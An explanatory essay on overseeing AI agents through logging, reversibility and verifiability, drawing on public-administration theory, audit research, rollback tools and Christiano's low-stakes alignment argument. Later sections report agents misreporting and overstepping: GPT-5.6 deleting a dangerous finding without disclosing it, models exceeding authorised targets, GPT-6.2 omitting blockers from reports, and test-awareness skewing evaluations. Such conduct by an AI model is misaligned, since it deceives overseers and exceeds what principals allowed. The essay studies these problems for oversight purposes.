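Government managers have long had to oversee work they can't see or can't judge. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted public agencies by whether managers can observe what staff do from day to day, which he called *outputs*, and whether they can observe what changes in the world as a result, which he called *outcomes*.

| Type | Can managers observe the work? | Can they observe the results? | Example | Matching agent actions |
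|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection | Postage code, blockchain payment |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Workplace safety inspection | Strategy memo, companion advice |
| Craft | No | Yes | Forest rangers' work | Thermostat, price quote |
| Coping | No | No | Teaching, police patrol | Poster, persuasion |

Wilson's types cover two columns of the eight-row table, roughly "recorded" and "verifiable", but not reversibility. Each type therefore includes two rows that differ only in whether anyone can undo the action. Teaching and police patrol are both coping work, for example, but a school can repeat a confusing lesson, while an officer can't take back a shot.

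Even the other two columns match only loosely. A manager can observe work without recording it, by standing behind a clerk. Work can also change type when its tools change. Many police officers now wear cameras, so their superiors can review encounters that only people on the street would have seen in 1989. That moves part of patrol from coping towards procedural work, just as recording the shop's phone calls changes where the price quote falls.

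Observing a result is also different from checking whether the work was correct. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, written for the US Justice Department, Wilson (1993) argues that big-city police departments have no real measure of overall success. Cities can count murders and robberies, but the police influence those numbers only partly, if at all, so a rise or fall doesn't necessarily reflect how well the police did their work. Wilson writes that the measures used instead are almost always measures of process, such as response times and arrest rates, which may have no relationship to crime or public order.

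Gregory (2000), in *Getting better but feeling worse?*, saw the same risk in New Zealand's public sector reforms. He argues that by separating outputs from outcomes, the country's Public Finance Act encouraged agencies to concentrate on outputs, which they could generally measure, instead of outcomes, which they often couldn't. He calls this *goal displacement*, in which means become ends in themselves. Citing Wilson, he doubts that a "production" model makes sense for social work or probation. A probation officer's record can show 20 visits a week without showing whether the visits stopped anyone from offending. Gregory argues from experience and theory, and doesn't measure how much effort moved from outcomes to outputs. He also credits the same reforms with huge improvements in financial management.

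Unlike the New Zealand reforms, which relied on measurement, American courts rely on written reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that when officials are expert enough, even their own managers can't judge the substance of their decisions, so oversight shifts to the procedure they followed. A judge reviewing an agency's decision looks at the record the agency compiled. Under the *Chenery* doctrine, the agency can defend its decision in court only with the reasons it gave at the time. In "hard look" review, the judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant material and explained its choice.

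The shop's owner could likewise require the agent's memo about France to name its sources, compare France with Germany and explain its recommendation. An employee could check all of this, and would catch an agent that had ignored half the evidence. But these checks cover only the process, so a memo could pass them all and still recommend the wrong country.

Wilson advised the police to choose smaller goals that they could check. A department could pick a park with frequent muggings or a bar with frequent brawls, and count incidents or survey residents before and after it acted. Some of the trouble might move to the next street, though Wilson thought that usually not all of it would. The shop could likewise run advertisements in France and Germany for a month and count the orders from each. The owner could then check the agent's sales forecast against those counts, though they wouldn't show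 which country would bring more profit over several years.

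## How do the three properties depend on one another?

None of the three properties guarantees another, but each can make another easier or harder to achieve. For example, a shop usually needs a record of an agent's actions to know what to undo, and it has to find mistakes while it can still undo them.

### A record of a deletion doesn't contain the file

Suppose the shop's agent deletes a list of suppliers, and the log shows that it did so at 10:42. The entry records the action, the agent and the time, but not the suppliers' addresses. To restore the list, the shop needs a copy from before 10:42.

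Some log entries contain the earlier state. If the entry for a price change reads "$60 to $50", an employee can use it to put the old price back. An entry that reads "price set to $50" is just as accurate but doesn't show which price to restore.

A record can also show what else needs undoing. Suppose the agent wrongly writes in its notes that trade customers get 20 percent off. Correcting the note takes seconds, but the shop also has to find every order the agent priced with it. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a method that uses a record of which later steps relied on which notes. It traces the steps that a faulty note may have affected, leaves alone any that have independent support, and reruns the rest if they matter to the answer. An order would stay as it is if the customer also had a valid 20 percent coupon. The method repairs the agent's notes and answers,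 but it can't undo an irreversible effect outside them.

Few researchers have worked on undoing the actions of AI agents that keep information from one task to the next. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to such agents and labelled each with the stages it covers, from observing and writing information to auditing and rollback. Retrieval appears in 269 works and auditing in 88, but rollback appears in only 27 (about 6 percent), the fewest of the ten stages. None of the works from before 2025 cover rollback, compared with 9.5 percent of those from 2026.

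Ding and colleagues argue that audit and rollback tend to fail together because both need information that the software must save when the agent acts. If nothing links an order to the note its price was based on, an auditor can't explain the price, and nobody can list the other orders that need correcting.

The figure of 27 is an estimate. When a second person labelled 236 of the works, the two labellers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that at least one of them had marked as covering rollback. The count also combines three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider the last one rarer still. The survey counts research rather than products, so it doesn't show how many businesses can restore their data.

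A second survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found something similar. It sorted tests and evaluations into 12 groups by what they measure. None of the groups tests rollback directly, and only two test it in part.

A good record can also stop an undo from causing new damage. After a restore, an agent may repeat an earlier request in slightly different words, and an outside service may treat it as new. Ding and colleagues warn that this can repeat an irreversible effect, such as a payment. To prevent the repeat, the software has to reuse the recorded result instead of sending the request again, much as AgentRewind does with the steps in its log.

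### A rule that the log can't decide

Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for payments above $500. Its agent makes three payments, but the log has no field for approval.

| Payment | Time | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:10 | Courier | $120 |
| 2 | 10:25 | Kettle supplier | $650 |
| 3 | 11:40 | Printer | $900 |

Payments 2 and 3 needed approval, but their log entries would look the same with or without it. An auditor with only this log can't tell whether the agent followed the rule. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a rule: comply, violate and *undecidable* (⊥).

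They also prove a condition under which a rule is undecidable. Let *π* be the rule, *L* the log, *F* the set of fields needed to decide the rule, and *S* the steps that could supply evidence, which here are the payments and any approvals. If at least one field in *F* appears in none of the log's entries for the steps in *S*, then *π*(*L*) = ⊥, so the rule is undecidable. This follows from their definition of a decidable rule, which requires every field in *F* to appear somewhere in those entries.

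In the example, *F* = {amount, approval}, but the log holds only {time, recipient, amount}. Approval is missing from every entry, so the rule is undecidable. Logging another 10,000 payments in the same format or signing the log wouldn't change this. The shop could ask the manager or search old emails, but that evidence would come from outside the log, and the manager might misremember.

The definition is stricter than common sense because it gives one verdict on the whole rule. Payment 1 clearly complied, since $120 is below the limit, but the definition doesn't judge it separately. The converse of the result doesn't hold. If the log contained an approval for payment 2 but nothing about payment 3, every field would appear somewhere in the log, but nobody could tell whether payment 3 complied.

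If the log has an approval field and the software writes "none" beside payment 2, the auditor can conclude that the agent broke the rule. A blank is less useful because it doesn't show whether anyone approved the payment.

A shop should therefore write its rules before it chooses what to log. If an auditor asks in December about a field that the software has left out since January, the shop can add it for new payments but can't fill it in for old ones. The result covers only rules that a machine can check from fields in a log. A complete approval field wouldn't show whether paying $650 for those kettles was sensible.

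### Finding a mistake before the undo window closes

Suppose a shop's bank lets customers cancel a payment within 24 hours of making it. The shop compares its bank statement with its invoices on the last day of each month. On March 3, its AI agent pays the wrong supplier. The bookkeeper discovers the mistake on March 31, after a detection delay of 28 days, but the undo window closed on March 4.

The payment was reversible, and the bookkeeper could check it. The shop still can't cancel it because the check came too late. Cancelling also takes time, so the shop can reverse the error only if

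detection delay + time to respond < undo window.

The next table shows how much the timing of the check matters. It assumes that wrong payments are equally likely at any time, that every check finds them all, and that staff need two hours to cancel one. So staff can cancel only the wrong payments made in the 22 hours before a check.

| Time between checks | Calculation | Share of wrong payments that staff can cancel |
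|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 22 ÷ 720 hours | 3% |
| 7 days | 22 ÷ 168 hours | 13% |
| 24 hours | 22 ÷ 24 hours | 92% |
| 12 hours | The longest total delay is 14 hours | 100% |

Even daily checks miss some errors, because a payment made just after one check is almost 24 hours old at the next. The shop could check every 12 hours, or schedule payments three days ahead to allow more time to cancel them. A better log or a more accurate checker wouldn't help if the bookkeeper still looked only once a month.

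The record also has to last long enough. If the software deletes approvals after 14 days, the bookkeeper can't use them to check a payment from March 3. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping evidence long enough for a person to discover an action's effect and respond. Customers may take longer than bookkeepers to notice a mistake, especially if nobody told them an agent had changed their account.

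### Checking a change before it becomes permanent

A shop can avoid this race by checking an action while the software can still discard it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EffectMatch, a program that does this for database changes. In the paper's main example, an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid.

1. The company's accounting software states the approved outcome: invoice 4711 changes from "pending" to "paid", and nothing else changes. The approval works once, and it lapses if the situation changes, for example if the company blocklists the supplier.
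2. EffectMatch confirms that it can observe or block every route by which the agent's command could make a lasting change. If it can't classify a route, it stops.
3. The database runs the command inside a transaction but does not *commit* it, which would make the changes permanent.
4. EffectMatch collects a record of every change in the open transaction. It finds the invoice update and also a new notification, which a *trigger*, a rule that the database runs automatically, has added.
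5. EffectMatch compares the approved changes with the actual ones. They differ, so it rolls back both changes. The invoice is "pending" again, and the notification is gone.
6. It saves the rejection so that later tasks, such as reconciling the accounts, don't start as if the invoice had been paid.

EffectMatch commits only when the actual changes match the approved ones exactly and it has established that its list of actual changes is complete. In the example, one change was approved but two occurred. The agent's command had returned success in step 3, so a log of tool calls would have shown one approved and successful update.

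The check depends on a complete record. When Zhang and colleagues left an extra change out of *E*, EffectMatch committed the wrong result in all 20 runs. The check also depends on the database keeping the change reversible until the comparison is finished.

The main tests used 12 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. Before running anything, the researchers worked out the correct result of each task from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules. In one task, a customer cancels an unshipped phone case but keeps a phone that has already arrived. The correct refund is 35, and the researchers changed it to 36 to test whether EffectMatch would detect the error.

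They also left out changes, repeated them and altered unrelated fields. These faults produced a wrong result in 39 combinations of task and fault. EffectMatch rejected the wrong result all three times in each combination and saved every correct result. A simpler safeguard, which discards the work only if a tool reports an error, caught none of the wrong results.

A larger test covered 206 tasks, each run three times for every row and method in the table. The last two rows include runs in which the fault did not affect the final result.

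| Outcome, out of 618 runs | Save everything | Discard after a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final state when nothing was wrong | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Wrong result saved after omitting a change | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong result saved after repeating a change | 138 | 138 | 0 |

For these 206 tasks, the correct result came from an earlier run without faults. The test therefore shows that EffectMatch can enforce a correct result it already has, but not that a business can produce one for each new request. The 12 main tasks are better evidence on that point, although the researchers wrote the rules by hand and chose tasks whose requests determined the correct result.

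The researchers also planted all the faults. In 108 runs of live AI agents on six of the 12 tasks, the agents always reached the correct result without help. Those runs show that EffectMatch can work alongside agents, but they don't measure how many of the agents' real mistakes it would catch. In three of the 54 runs that used EffectMatch, a correct result wasn't saved at first because of a flaw in how the two programs were connected, which the researchers then fixed.

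EffectMatch checks whether a result matches the approval, so it can't correct a bad approval. If the accounting software approves the wrong invoice, EffectMatch will commit the wrong change. It also covers only the tables and routes that someone has set it up to watch.

Outside services are the most important limit. In tests on GitHub, a website for sharing code, the program changed a discussion entry and then read it back. If the title differed from the approved one, the program blocked the next task but left the wrong title in place. Similarly, if a bank's reply to a payment request gets lost, EffectMatch can mark the result as uncertain, avoid resending the request, and delay writing "paid" in the shop's database until the check is done, but it can't recall money that has already left the bank.

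### When one property gets in the way of another

Undoing an action can destroy the evidence of it. Suppose the shop keeps the agent's log in the same database as its orders. The agent corrupts the orders at three o'clock, and an employee restores the backup from noon. This repairs the orders but removes the afternoon's log entries, including those that show what the agent did.

The shop can prevent this by keeping the log outside the stores that the agent reads and writes, as in the design from *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). According to the same paper, a complete rollback must remove or mark the abandoned steps in the agent's history, or the agent may load them again later. The rollback must still leave the auditor's copy of those steps intact. Chen and colleagues recommend isolating a faulty memory and recording where it came from and what it influenced before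 deleting it.

Records can also prevent a full undo. Suppose the agent copies a customer's home address into its notes by mistake. To reverse this completely, the shop has to delete the address from the notes, from any summary based on them and from the log. Ding and colleagues point out that a log which blocks all revisions can't satisfy a deletion request. Backups create the same problem, because the address stays in them for as long as the shop keeps them, which might be seven days.

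Logging only a hash of the address and storing records for less time would both help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests different storage periods for different kinds of action, limits on who can see the evidence, and keeping selected records for longer once a dispute begins. The shop might keep refund amounts for a year but delivery addresses for only a month. It would then be unable to investigate a delivery first disputed after six weeks.

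Checking a change before committing it can also delay other changes. EffectMatch locks the tables it watches until it commits or rolls back, so that nobody changes the data during the comparison. On 18 of the simulated tasks, it typically added about a thousandth of a second. But if a manager had to approve each change and took an hour to respond, the shop couldn't reasonably keep its orders locked that long. It would need to save the change as a separate draft, and someone might change the real order before the manager approved it.

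A missing record can delay even correct work. In 90 test runs, Zhang and colleagues stopped the software after it had saved a correct result but before it had saved the record of its decision. Later tasks did not start in any of the 90 runs, because there was no confirmation that the result was correct. Waiting is safer than guessing, but someone has to sort out each case by hand.

### Why people treat the three as one

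The confusion probably comes from software work, where an agent's actions often have all three properties at once. When the shop's agent corrected the postage program, for example, Git's history was both the record and the saved copy. Automatic tests may find a mistake within minutes, long before anyone deletes the old version.

Software work also accounted for nearly half of the agent tool calls in Anthropic's sample. A programmer who uses agents every day could easily come to expect that tests can check a logged action and a command can undo it. This is an inference from how programmers work. The mistaken belief can influence a deployment rule even if nobody holds it explicitly.

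Programmers built these safeguards over decades, mostly to deal with human mistakes, and an agent doesn't come with them. They have limits even in software, as Waghmare and Sufi found when an undo erased a colleague's work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that restoring a file doesn't withdraw a version the company has already released.

If the shop moves the agent from the postage program to customer refunds, it can keep logging every tool call in the same format. But the agent's refund tool has no cancel function, and no automatic test can check whether a kettle arrived cracked. The log would look as complete as before, but the shop could no longer undo the agent's actions and would have lost most of its ability to verify them.

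## Which property protects against an agent with the wrong aims?

Most of the mistakes described so far could have been accidents. But an agent can also be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues something other than what its principal wants. Suppose a shop trains its agent on customers' ratings, and the agent comes to pursue high ratings instead of correct refunds. It will correctly refund a kettle that arrived cracked, but it will also refund one that the customer dropped, because both refunds earn good ratings. A more capable version of the agent would do the same.

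In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a simplified version of this problem, called low-stakes alignment. His argument helps to show what recording, reversibility and verifiability can each do about a misaligned agent, though he doesn't use those terms.

### The low-stakes argument

A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. The argument has four steps.

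1. In a low-stakes situation, people care only about how well the AI system decides on average, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.
2. Developers can therefore train the system on the decisions that actually come up, without predicting every situation in which it might fail.
3. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but further training corrects it. Each bad decision costs little, so the bad period costs little too.
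4. The main remaining problem is to evaluate decisions well, because training improves the system only by the standard used to score it.

Christiano wants to solve the low-stakes case first and treat sudden catastrophes as a separate problem. He doesn't claim that real deployments are low-stakes. The condition is demanding. It rules out any AI system that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training, because developers might be unable to correct such a system.

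Reversibility can help a shop meet this condition. If staff can cancel any refund within a day, and they find a wrong one in time, fixing it takes a few minutes. But a reversible action can still be high-stakes, like the cancellable order for 10,000 kettles. A $2 voucher is low-stakes even if the shop can't withdraw it.

Verifiability makes the evaluations in step 4 possible, because someone has to establish that the customer dropped the kettle before training can teach the agent to refuse such refunds. Staff use records to find out which refunds to cancel, and trainers use them to find out what the agent did in each case they score.

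### How much the mistakes can cost

Christiano also states the goal mathematically. The total loss, compared with an aligned system, should be within *O*(*ρk*√*T*), which means at most some constant times *ρk*√*T*. Here *T* is the number of decisions, *ρ* is the largest loss that any one decision can cause if the system decides well afterwards, and *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before a result can be used in training.

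For example, suppose a bad decision costs the shop at most $10, training catches up after ten decisions, and the constant is 1.

| Decisions | Bound on the total loss | Loss if every decision goes as badly as possible | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $10,000,000 | $0.10 |

After 100 decisions, the bound equals the worst possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. After a million decisions, it is 1 percent of the worst possible loss.

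The bound is useful only if *ρ* and *k* are both small. If one decision could cost $1 million, for instance by publishing the customer database, the bound after 10,000 decisions would be $1 billion. The delay matters as much. If a shop's agent makes 100 decisions a day and the shop checks them every 30 days, it may wait 3,000 decisions before it can train the agent on a mistake. Even at $10 per mistake, the bound after a million decisions would be $30 million, three times the worst possible loss. Reversibility can lower *ρ*, but lowering *k* requires checking decisions earlier.

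The reasoning behind the bound splits the total loss into the loss from each decision. Suppose the shop would earn $100 if an aligned system made all three decisions. It would earn $97 if the real agent made the first decision and the aligned system made the rest, $97 if the real agent made the first two, and $92 if it made all three. The three decisions therefore cost $3, $0 and $5, which add up to the total loss of $8. Training that reduces the loss on each decision also reduces the total.

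Mathematicians have proved that, for some simple kinds of model, the total loss under this sort of training grows no faster than √*T*. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which today's agents use, but Christiano expects a similar result for them, partly because any difficulty in training would hold back an aligned model as well as a misaligned one.

One reader questioned that comparison. If the shop would otherwise rely on an experienced employee, it matters little that the agent comes close to the best model training could find, because the employee may be better than both.

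The argument also assumes that someone can measure the loss from each decision. Christiano acknowledges that this is impossible in practice, because feedback on some decisions takes years. He proposes the weaker goal of doing as well as an aligned system would expect to do with the information available. For the winter order of 500 kettles, the shop would judge whether the order was sensible given what was known in autumn, and it would still need someone able to judge that.

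### Objections from readers

Another reader suggested the simpler assumption that the AI system is already trying to do what its training rewards. Christiano replied that this is unclear because different aims can fit the same training examples. If every refund in training involved a cracked kettle and a photograph, "refund cracked kettles" and "refund anyone who sends a photograph" would fit equally well. The two aims would lead to different decisions if someone sent a photograph of an undamaged kettle.

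The two of them agreed that it is better to make assumptions about the situation than about the AI system, because an assumption about the system can include the result researchers want to prove without their noticing. A shop can use the same reasoning, since its staff don't need to know the agent's aims to test whether they can cancel a refund.

Another objection is that retraining spares the agent from having to handle unfamiliar cases correctly the first time, but the people or software scoring those cases still have to. If the shop starts selling gas stoves, the agent can learn the right response to a report of a leak only if someone can recognise that response. Christiano largely accepts this point and regards the step from questions that people can evaluate to questions they can't as a core part of the problem.

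The same reader wondered whether assuming low stakes might encourage training methods that raise them. For instance, a shop might remove its $50 approval limit so that the agent could learn from more cases. Christiano answered a related worry by saying that the assumption doesn't cover dangers created by the training method itself. That keeps the argument consistent, but a shop that removed the limit would still face larger losses.

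A more optimistic reader later argued that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, so the remaining danger comes from abrupt, irreversible actions. If so, reversibility would matter most. But the reader cited no specific test, and the two AI-written papers that expert graders rejected are evidence against the argument, because the agents failed there without doing anything irreversible.

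### Small harms can add up

Christiano thinks low-stakes situations can still be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps spread over many days. AI systems could still do great damage there if people didn't understand the steps.

Suppose the agent adds $2 to every refund because customers then rate it more highly. At 200 refunds a day, this costs the shop $400 a day, or $146,000 a year. Staff could cancel any of these refunds soon after the agent issued it. But if nobody compares refunds with orders until the end of the year, the shop can't reverse the total loss, because it would have to ask up to 73,000 customers to return $2 each.

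Accidental errors can also add up, but they may partly cancel out if some refunds are too high and others too low. A misaligned agent's errors tend to go in the same direction because they serve the same aim.

One reader replied to Christiano's scenario that something like it may already have happened. In this reader's view, some people understand what AI systems are doing and object, but the people who control the systems do not. A check wouldn't solve that problem, because nothing is corrected unless someone with the power to correct it wants to.

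People can also misjudge whether a decision is low-stakes. A shop that relied on the registry's "restorable" labels, most of which Sufi disputed, could greatly underestimate *ρ*. The agent is a poor judge too, since it may be misaligned and weigh the stakes by its own aim instead of the shop's.

Stakes can also look small because each principal sees only part of the harm. If 1,000 shops use the same model and an update makes it give wrong safety advice for a stove, each owner sees a few bad messages, but together the shops may have sent tens of thousands. Christiano's condition avoids this mistake by covering all AI systems, but a single shop cannot check whether it is met.

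### Why a misaligned agent can look useful

Many companies judge an agent by customer satisfaction and the share of tasks it completes. These figures mostly reflect results a user can see. A customer knows whether a refund arrived, but not whether the agent opened other customers' records while issuing it or deleted something the company will need later.

Suppose 100 customers ask for a $60 refund, and 80 of them qualify under the policy. An agent that follows the policy satisfies only those 80. An agent that refunds everyone satisfies all 100 but costs the shop an extra $1,200. The second agent is better if satisfaction is the only measure, and training on ratings would push the first to refund everyone too. This is the problem left over in step 4, where training works as intended but with the wrong standard.

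Task-completion figures have the same weakness. Suppose the agent deletes each customer's photograph after paying the refund, because a case with no attachments closes faster. The customer is happy and the software marks the case as resolved, so the agent looks fast and popular. The problem appears only months later, when the shop asks the manufacturer to pay for the cracked kettles and has no proof of the damage.

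Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) describe a more serious example, from a simulation, in *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*. They told models to act as research agents with several findings, one of them potentially dangerous, such as a fast way to factor the large numbers behind much of today's encryption. The agent could send only one report, and the prompt warned that reports often leaked to the military. In 57 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 deleted the dangerous finding and left it out of its report. A reader would have received accurate descriptions of the routine findings and had no reason to complain.

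The scenario puts unusual pressure on the model, so the 57 percent doesn't indicate how often GPT-5.6 destroys ordinary research. The other models, including GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Claude, rarely deleted the result and disclosed every deletion. GPT-5.6 may have been trying to prevent harm, so its behaviour doesn't show that its aims were bad. Whatever its reason, the organisation lost a result that the prompt said no human could find in a lifetime, and nothing in the report indicated the loss.

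Developers can measure some of these hidden effects directly. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was also significantly less likely to cause data loss or make unauthorised transactions in realistic workplace tests. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI could obtain them only by testing for side effects separately, because a completion rate measures only whether the model finished the task. Cao and colleagues likewise found hidden violations in apparently successful runs by also checking the agent's steps.

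User feedback catches some problems. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. He considers it brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants, and he thinks it pursues what an AI grader would score highly, which may differ from the user's intent. This is one commentator's reading of the reactions, but it is consistent with feedback catching some problems, because users can easily notice when an agent does something they didn't ask for if it appears in the result.

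### Obstacles missing from GPT-6.2's reports

A principal might try to fill these gaps by asking the agent to report any problems, but the agent may not do so reliably. In November 2026, OpenAI released two models that scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

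Suppose the shop asks its agent to compare 40 refunds with the courier's damage reports. The file of reports is missing, so the agent checks only that the amounts match the orders. It then writes, "I reviewed all 40 refunds and found no errors." This may be true, but the owner will probably assume that the agent also checked for damage. A log of tool calls would show the failed attempt to open the file.

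The shop therefore can't treat a report that mentions no problems as evidence that there were none. It also can't assume that a newer model will report more honestly because it is more capable or does better on other tests. Reports are still useful, though. If an agent mentions a missing file, the owner learns something worth knowing and can quickly confirm it.

The omissions reveal much less about the models' aims. A model could leave out an obstacle because it intended to mislead, because its training rewarded confident summaries, or because it judged the detail unimportant. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", and "deception" usually implies an intention to mislead. OpenAI also advertises that both models use fewer words to do their work, and shorter reports might simply leave more out, although OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation.

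OpenAI also found that giving Codex, its coding agent, additional instructions substantially reduced the omissions. That fits a habit of poor reporting better than a determined effort to conceal, but it doesn't rule out such an effort, because a model with the wrong aims may still follow instructions about its reports.

More tests of the same kind might not settle the question, because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the system card as showing more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already acknowledged that this awareness limits what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can establish. The omission rate in daily use could therefore be higher or lower than in the tests, and a shop can find out only by comparing the agent's reports with a log that the agent didn't write.

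## How should the three properties shape a decision to deploy?

One agent may edit drafts, pay suppliers and answer the phone, so a shop has to decide separately for each kind of action whether to allow it. A good first step is to check which of the three properties the action lacks, because a safeguard that makes up for one missing property often does nothing for another.

### Matching the safeguard to the gap

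| Missing property | Safeguard that helps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Logging by software that the agent can't change | The payment program writes an entry for every refund |
| Reversibility | Approval or a delay before the action | An employee reads an email before it goes out |
| Verifiability | A narrower task, or experts who check a sample | The agent lists postage costs instead of recommending a country |

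Logging has to be independent of the agent, because the agent's own report may leave out what went wrong. But if the agent emails a customer's home address to a stranger, even a perfect log can only show the shop which address went to whom. It can't undo the disclosure. More logging wouldn't help with the memo about France either, because the owner would still have no standard to judge it by.

Approval works for the email because an employee can compare the recipient with the order while the message is still a draft. It fails when the approver can't tell a good action from a bad one, and a delay has the same weakness. An employee who has to approve the memo about France can only guess, and the approval may make the memo look more reliable than it is. Neither approval nor a delay makes up for a missing record. If the software doesn't log the call that the employee approved, nobody can later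 show whether the agent made that call or a different one.

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition" for work that is hard to check. A principal delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and splits a harder task until it can verify each part with the checks available. Splitting the memo would leave its sales forecast as uncertain as before, but the owner could see which part needs her own judgement.

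If the shop can't narrow the task, an expert can check a random sample of the agent's actions. If the agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of its actions, a sample of 300 would contain no mistakes only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So if an expert who spots every mistake finds none in 300 actions, the shop can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. This helps the shop decide whether to keep using the agent, but it does little to protect against a mistake in any one irreversible action. An expert who reads a tenth of yesterday's emails will miss about nine in ten of the mistakes, and customers will already have received the emails containing the rest.

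An action needs a safeguard for each property it lacks. The phone call in which the agent talks a customer out of cancelling is not recorded, reversible or verifiable, and recording it would fix only the first of these. The shop can also decide not to delegate such calls.

### An estimate of what each safeguard is worth

A simple formula shows how much a shop gains by improving each property. Suppose an action goes wrong with probability *p*, and an error costs *L* if nobody repairs it. Let *q* be the chance that the log captures the error, *v* the chance that someone catches a recorded error in time to undo it, and *r* the share of the loss that the undo repairs. Then

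expected loss per action = *pL*(1 − *qvr*).

Without repairs, the average loss would be *pL*. A repair requires a record, a timely check and a working undo, so repairs prevent a fraction *q* × *v* × *r* of that loss.

As an invented example, suppose *p* is 1 percent and *L* is $10,000, so *pL* is $100. If *q* is 0.95, *v* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.9, their product is 0.513, so repairs save an expected $51.30 per action and leave an expected loss of $48.70.

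| Situation | *q* | *v* | *r* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | $48.70 |
| Perfect logging | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | $46.00 |
| Perfect undo | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1 | $43.00 |
| Better checking | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $23.05 |
| No undo | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0 | $100.00 |

Better checking saves $25.65, while perfect logging saves only $2.70 because the log was already good. A shop that buys a better log because logs are easy to buy would not fix its main weakness, which is checking.

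When *r* is zero, the loss is $100 whatever the values of *q* and *v*, and the shop can reduce it only by making errors rarer or cheaper. If an approver stops 80 percent of errors before they take effect, *p* falls to 0.2 percent and the loss to $20. An approval that takes a minute of an employee's time at $30 an hour costs 50 cents, so it is worth using to save $80. For an email in which a mistake would cost $40, the same approval saves 32 cents, which is less than it costs.

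The model makes several assumptions:

- Every error costs the same.
- Nobody repairs an error that left no record, although in practice a customer may complain about one.
- Logging, checking, false alarms and the undo itself cost nothing.
- The log is as likely to capture a harmful error as a trivial one. A misaligned agent that avoids the log when it breaks a rule would make *q* lowest for the worst errors.

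The value of *v* also doesn't show whether an error is detected before the undo window closes. A check that runs before the change becomes permanent, such as EffectMatch, lowers *p* instead, because it stops the error from taking effect.

A blanket rollback doesn't fit the formula, because it needs no diagnosis. Suppose the agent works on a test copy of the shop's database that the software resets every night. The reset removes even errors that nobody recorded or noticed, so the expected loss is *pL*(1 − *r*), or $10 in the example. It also removes the day's correct work, which is acceptable in a trial but not with live orders. If live orders are corrupted, the owner can restore the noon backup without knowing which action was responsible, but someone has to notice the problem first.

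### Four schemes and the properties they use

Existing schemes differ in which properties they use, but most give reversibility the largest role. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose rules for delegating work to agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, now in version 1.5) is guidance for organisations from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a user and several agents share a web browser. The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

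| Scheme | Record | Reversibility | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | A permanent history of who delegated what to whom | Determines the agent's permissions and the response to a failure | Determines how far to split a task |
| IMDA | Logs that nobody can delete, and a separate identity for each agent | A risk factor, and a reason to require approval | Tests before release, and reviewers with the right expertise |
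| Mozannar and colleagues | A stored history of each session | A reason to require approval | The user can go through the agent's steps |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs (Article 12) | Overseers can reverse an output (Article 14) | A suitable level of accuracy (Article 15) |

In Magentic-UI, an "action guard" decides when to ask the user for approval. The developer labels each type of action in advance. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the user must approve it. Scrolling is "never irreversible", so it goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", since the button could turn a page or place an order, so a language model decides whether the click needs approval.

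These labels don't cover whether the user can judge the action. A user may have to approve the upload of a 40-page contract that only a lawyer could assess, while the agent can make a reversible change without approval even if nobody can check it. Magentic-UI handles checking separately, at the end of the task, when the user can read the steps or ask the agent about them. Reading the steps is the better check, because an agent's answers can repeat its mistakes.

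IMDA's framework treats reversibility as one of five factors that determine how much harm an error would do. An agent that schedules meetings can easily reschedule them, while one that emails outsiders can't take the emails back. A change to a database may also be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a sale. The framework recommends human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice the typical length.

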